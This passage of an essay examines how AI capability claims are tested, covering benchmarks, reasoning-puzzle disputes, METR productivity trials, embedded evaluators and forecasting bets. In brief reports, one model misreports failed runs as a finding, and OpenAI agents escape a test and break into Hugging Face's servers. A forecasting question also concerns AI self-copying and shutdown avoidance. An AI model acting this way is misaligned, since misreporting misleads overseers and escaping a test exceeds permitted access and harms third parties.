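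Flaws in the test probably explain part of the low early score. The first agents had one hour per project and lacked much of the software they needed. But the organisers had fixed the worst of these problems before they tested Claude Opus 4.5, which scored only 4%, and the best score was still 4% in February 2026. Most of the rise to 41.3% came after that, so better models are the most likely explanation.

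Benchmark results depend at least as much on the choice of tasks as on the model. In February 2026, the best system scored 4% on the Remote Labor Index, while another had already matched or beaten professionals on 74% of the tasks in GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of work from 44 occupations. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* had pointed out the same contrast when the Remote Labor Index first appeared. Both results are believable because the tasks differ. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing tasks that take about seven hours, while the Remote Labor Index consists of multimedia projects that take several days. People could therefore support either side of the dispute over whether AI can do remote work by choosing which benchmark to cite.

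A benchmark itself can also be flawed. In October 2026, Epoch AI verified one benchmark, found three flawed, and lacked the information to grade four more (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

### An employer tries to replace itself

Brand and Burnham expected that even a near-perfect score on these benchmarks would not show that AI could take over whole jobs, because every task comes with complete instructions that don't change partway through. Epoch AI therefore tested models on its own work. In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), its researcher Anson Ho called the reliance on benchmarks "fundamentally flawed" and tried to hand over his own tasks to AI, which failed all of them.

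In October 2026 the group repeated the exercise with six models and 11 tasks, including designing graphics and planning research. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) still call this a failure in *We tried to automate Epoch*, because a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about those models, and someone who read only the write-up could have believed it.

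Newer models did better a month later. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, but Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. When analysing a data centre, two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor.

The finding that no model passed anything covers only the parts of the job that AI has not yet taken over. The October test originally included making a basic chart. Epoch removed that task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and the group now partly automates chart-making. Epoch was open about the removal, which is a sensible way to look for remaining weaknesses. But if testers drop each task once AI can do it, the remaining score will always suggest that AI can't do the work.

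In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had workers judge AI's output on text tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. They estimated that success rose from roughly 60% in mid-2024 to above 70% by the third quarter of 2025. Their 2030 forecast is for work of "minimally sufficient quality", whereas Epoch required work it would publish. For whole professional tasks without supervision, level 2 is settled, but whether AI has reached level 3 depends on how good the work has to be. AI had not reached level 3 by Epoch's standard as of November 2026.

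### Sixteen correct answers out of sixteen

Much simpler tasks also show a gap between succeeding once and succeeding reliably. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) contains 544 questions that most people can answer in a minute or two, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. Each model answered every question six times without tools, and the researchers used those answers to estimate how often a model would get all four variants right four times each, which requires 16 correct answers in a row.

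The best five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. On the stricter measure they averaged 86%, and GPT-6.2 Astra did best with 92.4%.

A drop of this kind is unavoidable when one mistake fails the whole set, but these models did better than they would have if their errors were random. With random errors, GPT-6.2 Astra's single-try score of 97.8% would have given it 16 out of 16 only about 70% of the time. It did better, so its errors must be concentrated in a few questions that it repeatedly gets wrong. Across all 18 models in the study, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model failed every time. Users can handle these failures more easily than random mistakes because they can learn which questions to expect them on.

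About 73% of the wrong answers were visual errors, mostly miscounting objects or misjudging a position or direction. Thinking for longer hardly helped with these. When the researchers reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, its strict score fell by 42 points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but by only 3 on visual ones. In another 8% of wrong answers, the model missed a detail the researchers had changed, solving the original version of a famous riddle or accepting a false premise.

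People did less well than the title suggests. The researchers kept a question only if at least three of four volunteers had solved its original version, yet a single volunteer was right only 90.8% of the time on those originals, which is below the best models' score on a single try. The researchers didn't ask the volunteers to answer 16 times in a row, so it isn't known whether they would have been more consistent than the models. The researchers had also picked questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the set is a poor sample of simple tasks in general.

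Two other studies from November 2026 fit this mixed picture. *HumanSightBench* (2026) reports that models are consistently weak on 2,876 visual questions that people find easy. *HumanVQA* (2026) compares models with the answers that most participants agreed on. Gemini 3.8 Flash missed 28 items that people got right, but every model tested got at least 32 right that people missed. The claim that AI can't do things any child can do was true of particular questions and models, but it is a poor guide to how a model and a person would compare on a fair sample.

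### A collapse that depended on the test

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which many readers took as proof that AI models can't reason. The researchers gave four kinds of puzzle, at increasing levels of difficulty, to ordinary models and to "reasoning" models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. Ordinary models did as well or better on the easiest versions, and reasoning models did better on the moderately hard ones. Beyond a certain difficulty, both kinds scored zero. Near that point the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their output limit.

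The researchers cautiously suggested that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". This was still an impossibility argument, and it rested on a few models in one kind of test.

The best-known of the puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models had to write out every move, and one illegal move counted as failure. A model that gets 99.9% of its moves right would finish as follows:

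| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect list |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 1.7% |
| 15 | 32,767 | less than 1 in 100 trillion |

A sudden collapse can therefore appear even if the model is as good at each move as before, just as strict scoring had made some abilities seem to emerge suddenly.

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, appeared within days. Alex Lawsen of Open Philanthropy, who listed the AI model Claude Opus as a co-author, objected that some of the long solutions exceeded the models' output limit, and noted that models sometimes wrote that they were stopping for that reason. When he asked instead for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote one correctly. He also pointed out that Apple had marked models wrong for failing to solve some river-crossing puzzles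 that had no solution. In these puzzles, pairs of people must cross in a small boat under certain restrictions, which is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three.

The objection about impossible puzzles is decisive for the cases it covers. The objection about length is only partly right. At about ten tokens (word fragments) a move, a 12-disk solution fits within the 64,000-token limit, not counting the tokens the model uses for thinking, yet the models were already failing at eight to ten disks. Lawsen later explained that he had meant the reply partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes. By then, many people had shared it as a complete refutation, just as others had shared the original paper as proof.

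Experiments did more than either paper to settle this. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues in Spain reran both puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (July 2025). Models easily solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when given only solvable puzzles, which showed that Apple's river-crossing test was faulty. On the Tower of Hanoi, Apple had found a real weakness, since models still stumbled at around eight disks even when they could give their answer a few moves at a time.

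In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used a small, fairly cheap model to solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, completing all 1,048,575 moves without an error. They told the model the strategy, asked for each move in a separate query, and repeated each query until one answer was far enough ahead of the others. The individual answers were still unreliable, but voting caught the mistakes. Quantum engineers had used extra qubits to correct errors in a similar way, and a builder of molecular structures would need some equivalent.

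So Apple's result settles a modest claim at level 3, about particular models of early 2025 writing out long solutions unaided. It did not test whether machines can carry out a long chain of reasoning, and the proofs of 2026 have made it untenable to claim that they can't.

### Whether AI saves anybody time

In early 2025, Joel Becker and colleagues at the non-profit evaluator METR ran a randomised trial to test whether AI tools that can do programming tasks are also worth using. They recruited 16 experienced developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to be done with or without access to AI.

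The developers took 19% longer when they used AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39% longer). They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. They accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions, and spent time reading and correcting the ones they accepted.

METR's trial was the best evidence of its kind, and it showed that people can be badly wrong about their own speed. Its findings were much narrower than the headlines suggested. The 16 developers knew their own code extremely well, the projects were large and had high standards, and most of the work used models that are now several generations old. METR said that a trial this small can't establish what AI does for programmers in general.

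METR began a larger study in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In *We are changing our developer productivity experiment design* (February 2026), it reported that ten developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). New recruits took an estimated 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on how long either group took.

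By then, though, the experiment was becoming unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they might have to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. AI probably helps most on those tasks, so the study likely underestimated the benefit. METR judged the data too weak to rely on and began changing the design. The more useful a tool becomes, the harder it is to find a representative group of people willing to work without it.

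In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated how often agents in its own laboratory completed the research tasks it gave them without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The October rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

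How much time that saves depends on how long it takes to check the result. Suppose a researcher hands over a three-hour task, spends half an hour checking the result, and has to start again if it is unusable. At a 23% success rate the researcher saves about 11 minutes per task on average, and at 46% about 53 minutes, so doubling the success rate multiplies the saving almost fivefold. If checking takes an hour and a half, the researcher loses time at either rate. The developers in METR's first trial may have lost time for this reason, while a mathematician with a Lean proof has very little to check.

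OpenAI's figure has two weaknesses. Researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, and their choices may have changed since March, either because they trust the agents with harder work or because they have learned what the agents are good at. OpenAI is also reporting on its own product, and outsiders can examine the estimate only if the company gives them access. Even so, a company trying to impress investors would probably not have published a 54% failure rate. The figure is good evidence for level 2 on half-day research tasks, with the agents succeeding about half the time. It doesn't show that the agents pay for themselves, since the median researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

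In a July 2026 survey of 1,106 employed Americans by Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos, one in five said that AI now did all or most of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. Data analysis was the most common, at 7.1%. People may misjudge how much time AI saves them, as the developers in METR's study did, but they are more likely to know whether they still send the work to somebody else. The survey is direct evidence that AI has replaced human work on some tasks, though it did not measure whether anyone had lost a job as a result.

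## 2025 and 2026: who tests AI claims, and how opponents can agree on a test

Outsiders can check most claims about the strongest AI systems only on the developer's terms, including OpenAI's figures for its research agents. They therefore have to consider what each party gains from a claim and whether anyone with less at stake has looked at the evidence.

### Incentives that pull both ways

In the nanotechnology dispute, the NNI's backers gained if the public believed assemblers were impossible, so a careful reader could discount their denials a little. An AI company gains customers and investors by advertising what its systems can do, but it may avoid regulation by playing down the dangers, often of the same abilities it advertises.

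*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report said about how much AI speeds up the company's own research. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and considered this more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of the leading indicators in it implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was defensible, but it hid how close the estimate was to two.

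A month later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his first concern was AI's growing role in building the next AI, and called on the industry to slow down. Cynics treat such warnings as advertising, because calling a product very dangerous implies that it is powerful. Whether or not the cynics are right, a reader who knows the company's incentives still can't tell whether to adjust its statements up or down.

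A scientist who has spent years arguing that language models are a dead end also has something to lose by admitting that they work. Evaluators depend on companies for access, and METR has acknowledged that it could lose access later if it criticises a company's redactions. METR also depends on donors, who committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, partly to track AI systems that improve themselves. It therefore has some stake in that subject remaining important.

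### Evaluators inside the companies

OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations of unreleased models since it launched GPT-4 in 2023. METR tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude in informal pilots under confidentiality agreements, and in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* it asked people not to call this work an audit.

By early 2026 evaluators had much better access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let the evaluators use their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited chains of thought. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Six people received company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their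 reports, as Boero emphasised in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require redactions.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication. A delay can matter as much as a redaction, because companies replace their models every few months and a late report may describe a model no longer in use.

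The formal terms of a review are a poor guide to how much the public will learn. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review, but Anthropic removed nothing. From METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published two weeks later, Anthropic redacted what METR described as "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", saying that the information could help other developers go faster. The second team had seen far more sensitive information than the first, which had seen only a risk report. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know how much is missing.

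Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the second assessment. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to it for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment apart from free use of the models. Its staff concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

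Their main evidence was an index combining many benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval accounts only for statistical noise. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR had also seen internal measures that it could not publish, so people who haven't seen them have less reason than METR to be confident in the figure of two.

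The assessment also showed that Anthropic had control over the work. Midway through, the company dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR disclosed this, and also that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic.

A month before the new access began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR itself acknowledges strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of those employees. Gyges thought the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

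Gyges is right that evaluators lack authority. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, who can penalise a bank, whereas METR can only publish its findings. The charge of dependence is harder to judge. In May 2026 METR found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models in use in July had been low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. A reviewer who only wanted to please the company would be unlikely to have published either finding, though a friendly one might still have been too gentle.

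Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies rarely make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to escape human control. More staff and stronger powers would not solve this problem. An auditor can check a company's accounts because accountants agree on what counts as profit. Smalley and Drexler had no such agreed quantity, and full access to a laboratory would not have given them one.

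### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators also need employees to feel free to talk to them. On 1 October 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. The three denied it in an open letter on 8 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

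ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said, without giving details, that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had itself brought METR in to investigate a July incident in which a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring and, according to the letter, had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

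Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. Companies have secrets that employees should not share, even with a well-meaning evaluator, but a company can also accuse an employee of sharing "sensitive information" because the employee said something embarrassing. The researchers feared that the affair had made former colleagues afraid to speak. If so, evaluators will learn less, regardless of what their contracts allow. A written rule about what staff may tell an evaluator, agreed before the work starts, would protect employees as well as company secrets.

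### Lessons that others have drawn from nanotechnology

Several writers have compared AI with nanotechnology, but mostly to ask how nanotechnology kept public support rather than how people judged its feasibility. In 2023 Andrew Maynard and Sean Dudley argued in The Conversation that nanotechnology thrived because its leaders also consulted educators, activists and other people with no technical training. They thought AI policy was relying too much on company executives and technical experts.

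Maynard worked on nanotechnology's risks for the US government in those years, so he knows the consultations well. But he and Dudley offer no comparison with a technology that succeeded without such consultation, and chipmakers had strong commercial reasons to shrink transistors regardless of activists' views. They also praise the 2003 nanotechnology Act for writing broad participation into law. Congress had dropped the feasibility study of molecular manufacturing from that Act, so a commitment to consultation evidently did not guarantee a test of the disputed claim.

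Their advice is most useful on consequences, level 5 of the five-level scale, where people outside the field often know more than the experts. It could also improve the choice of tasks in a test, since a freelance animator knows better than an AI researcher what a client would pay for.

*How Nanotechnology Survived The Failure of Its Metaphor*, a 2026 essay by a writer who studied nanotechnology in India, draws a different lesson. It argues that the public picture of tiny machines was wrong but the science still prospered in vaccines, displays and computer chips. This was possible because the science did not depend on the picture, companies could drop the word "nano", and the government was patient, spending about $45 billion over 25 years. The essay rates AI worse on all three, because the idea of a thinking machine is part of the field's name and its products, and because private investors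 have invested at least ten times as much.

The history behind this is shaky. The essay treats Smalley's finger arguments as decisive and counts the success of wet chemistry as confirmation. But researchers in Ottawa have since placed carbon with a single tool in a vacuum, and the success of one method isn't evidence that another is impossible. Nor did nanoscale chemistry really survive the failure of an earlier vision, because the NNI had mostly funded such chemistry from the start.

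AI is probably also easier to separate from its image than the essay suggests. After earlier disappointments, many researchers avoided the term "artificial intelligence" and described their work as machine learning or speech recognition. Banks bought LeCun's network to read cheques, and a proof that passes Lean's checks is correct whether or not the system that wrote it understood anything. The point about patience is stronger. The NNI's $45 billion is about $1.8 billion a year, and no investor needed it back by a certain date, but AI investors could lose heavily if a true claim about capability takes ten years longer than expected to pay off.

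### Bets and forecasts

Opponents who can't agree on the evidence can still commit to predictions. In late 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano looked for a near-term event on which they disagreed. Yudkowsky has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, while Christiano, a safety researcher, expected more gradual AI progress than Yudkowsky did. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and Christiano recorded the terms in 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal.

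In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, had asked much the same question of AI experts and of "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests.

| Forecaster | Chance given to AI reaching gold by 2025 |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% |
| Christiano | 8% |
| AI experts | 8.6% |
| Yudkowsky | at least 16% |

Yudkowsky did best, but he too had thought the result unlikely. His probability was at least twice Christiano's, so anyone who had found the two men equally credible should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one. If no system had won gold, the same person should have favoured Christiano by only 92 to 84, or about 1.1 to one. The bet could therefore change opinion much only if an event that both men thought unlikely happened. If one had said 10% and the other 90%, either outcome would have shifted the odds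 by a factor of nine.

It also did little to settle their underlying disagreement over whether AI would transform the world suddenly, because a gold medal in 2025 is compatible with fast but steady progress. Christiano had separately given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the contest's hardest problem by then, and neither system did in 2025.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, has used bets to make optimists commit themselves. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk $100,000 that AI would not match general human abilities by 2029. With the computer scientist Ernest Davis he wrote five tests, including cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, and promised to concede if AI passed three. Others raised the stake to $500,000. Musk never accepted, but that is weak evidence about AI, since a very rich man has little reason to accept a bet of that size.

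At the end of 2024 Marcus did find an opponent, Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI as its senior adviser on preparing for such systems. If AI can do at least eight of ten tasks they listed by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000. Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning to break even at those odds, so he showed great confidence by accepting them. Marcus could sensibly have taken the bet even if he thought he had only a 20% chance of winning.

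Some items on the list are clear, such as turning written proofs into a form that a computer can check. Others leave much to the judges. For a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery, they may have to decide whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would qualify, since mathematics has no Nobel Prize. The results for Pulitzer-calibre books and Oscar-calibre screenplays, which are also on the list, could depend on taste.

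The institute has tried to find out why informed people disagree. The 169 participants in its 2022 tournament spent months exchanging arguments, but this hardly brought their forecasts closer. At the end, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%.

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together on the questions that divide them. Eleven participants who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics spent eight weeks looking for events before 2030 that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reports that the worried group's median estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The best question they found was whether an evaluator such as METR would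 discover that AI systems could copy themselves, gather resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to remove only about 5% of their disagreement.

This was still a useful finding. The two groups differed mainly about the longer term, so no test in the next few years was likely to reconcile them. People who disagree about what AI will do by 2100 may still be able to settle disputes about what it can do now.

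The forecasts have a poor record on AI. When the institute checked the 2022 tournament three years later, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.3% to what happened on four AI benchmarks, and the experts 24.6%. Both groups had expected slower progress. Accuracy on these short-term questions had no clear relation to people's views on extinction, so the result doesn't show which side was right about that. In 2025 the institute started a standing panel of more than 300 experts. The median member gave AI a 20% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. One of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, was resolved in 2026.

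Repeated errors in the same direction suggest that these panels are too cautious about AI, rather than unlucky. Keeping the forecasts on record exposed this pattern, but it could not help anyone in 2022 decide which forecast to believe. For that, people need a measurement they can take before the deadline, as Fermi's group did with *k*.

### A test for March 2028

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. As the aim stands, neither side could lose an argument over whether OpenAI had achieved it, because OpenAI could call almost any capable agent a researcher and a sceptic could always name something the agent can't do. The US Army avoided that problem in 1908 by writing requirements for speed, passengers and flying time into its contract with the Wrights.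 The following design sets similar requirements for OpenAI's aim.

**The claim.** One finished project would be enough for level 2 (somebody has done it once), and OpenAI's agents may manage that long before 2028. The word "researcher" suggests level 3, reliability. A suitable claim is that an agent, given a written question, the relevant code and a fixed computing budget, produces work that a research manager would accept about as often as the work of OpenAI's own staff. How much faster AI research would go is a separate question, at level 5. Kwa, a researcher at METR, gives reasons to expect that a large increase in the code a company writes will speed up its research much less. For example, if writing code takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the research goes only twice as fast.

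The early measurement could use the two-to-four-hour tasks on which OpenAI's agents scored 46% in October 2026. An outside assessor would draw them at random from everything OpenAI's researchers planned to do, before anyone decided which tasks to give to an agent. The mix of tasks would have to stay fixed, because the agents do much better on some kinds than others. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, their best kind, and 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that serves models, their worst. In a sample of only these two kinds, raising the share of monitoring tasks from 39% to 65% would lift the overall score from 46% to 60% even if the agents hadn't improved. Each round would also need new tasks, so that nobody could train a model on the old ones.

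**The number of tasks.** Suppose optimists expect 60% by the next round and sceptics expect no change. Both want a test that would report a difference by chance only 5% of the time if nothing had changed (5% significance), and would detect a real rise to 60% four times out of five (80% power). The normal curve turns those two requirements into the numbers 1.96 and 0.84, and the number of tasks needed in each round is:

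*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.46 × 0.54 + 0.60 × 0.40) / (0.60 − 0.46)² ≈ 195

The middle bracket measures how much chance affects the two scores, and the last is the square of the gap between them. About 200 tasks per round are therefore enough. With only 50, the test would miss a real rise to 60% about seven times out of ten. Detecting a rise half as large, to 53%, would take about 800 tasks per round.

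These figures assume that the tasks are independent. If each project supplied five tasks, and results within a project had a correlation of 0.2, each round would need about 360 tasks.

Each side would choose one judge, and those two would choose a third. The judges would not know whether a person or an agent had done the work, so the sample would have to include some work by people, in the same format. If the judges accept one bad result in ten and reject one good result in ten, true rates of 46% and 60% will look like 47% and 58%, and each round will need about 310 tasks instead of 200 to tell them apart. A trial run on work of known quality would show how often the judges make mistakes.

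With 200 tasks in each round, a rise of ten percentage points is just large enough to count. If the agents succeed on 92 tasks in the first round, they need to succeed on 112 in the second. Both sides would agree beforehand that a smaller rise leaves the question open.

Success on half-day tasks does not show that an agent can do a researcher's job, so the final round in March 2028 would use projects that take a person about two weeks. The agents would pass if the test showed, with 95% confidence, that their success rate was no more than 15 percentage points below that of OpenAI's staff. If the true success rate is 70% for both, the test would need about 115 projects by agents and 115 by people. The staff would be doing projects of this kind anyway, so the test would mainly require extra computing and judges' time.

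**The concessions.** Each side would sign a statement of what it will accept:

| Result in March 2028 | OpenAI accepts | Sceptics accept |
|---|---|---|
| The agents pass | The test did not measure cost or faster progress | AI does this kind of research about as reliably as OpenAI's staff |
| The agents are clearly more than 15 points behind | It missed its aim | A later system might still pass |
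| The result falls in between | It has not shown that it met its aim | They have not shown that it failed |

The agreement would also have to set limits on redactions before the first round. OpenAI could keep the content of every task secret, since a description of an unfinished experiment might help a competitor. But it would have to publish the number of successes for each type of task, the number of tasks it excluded and why, and how often the judges disagreed. This information would reveal little about how OpenAI trains its models, and without it the public would again have to take the assessor's word for the result.
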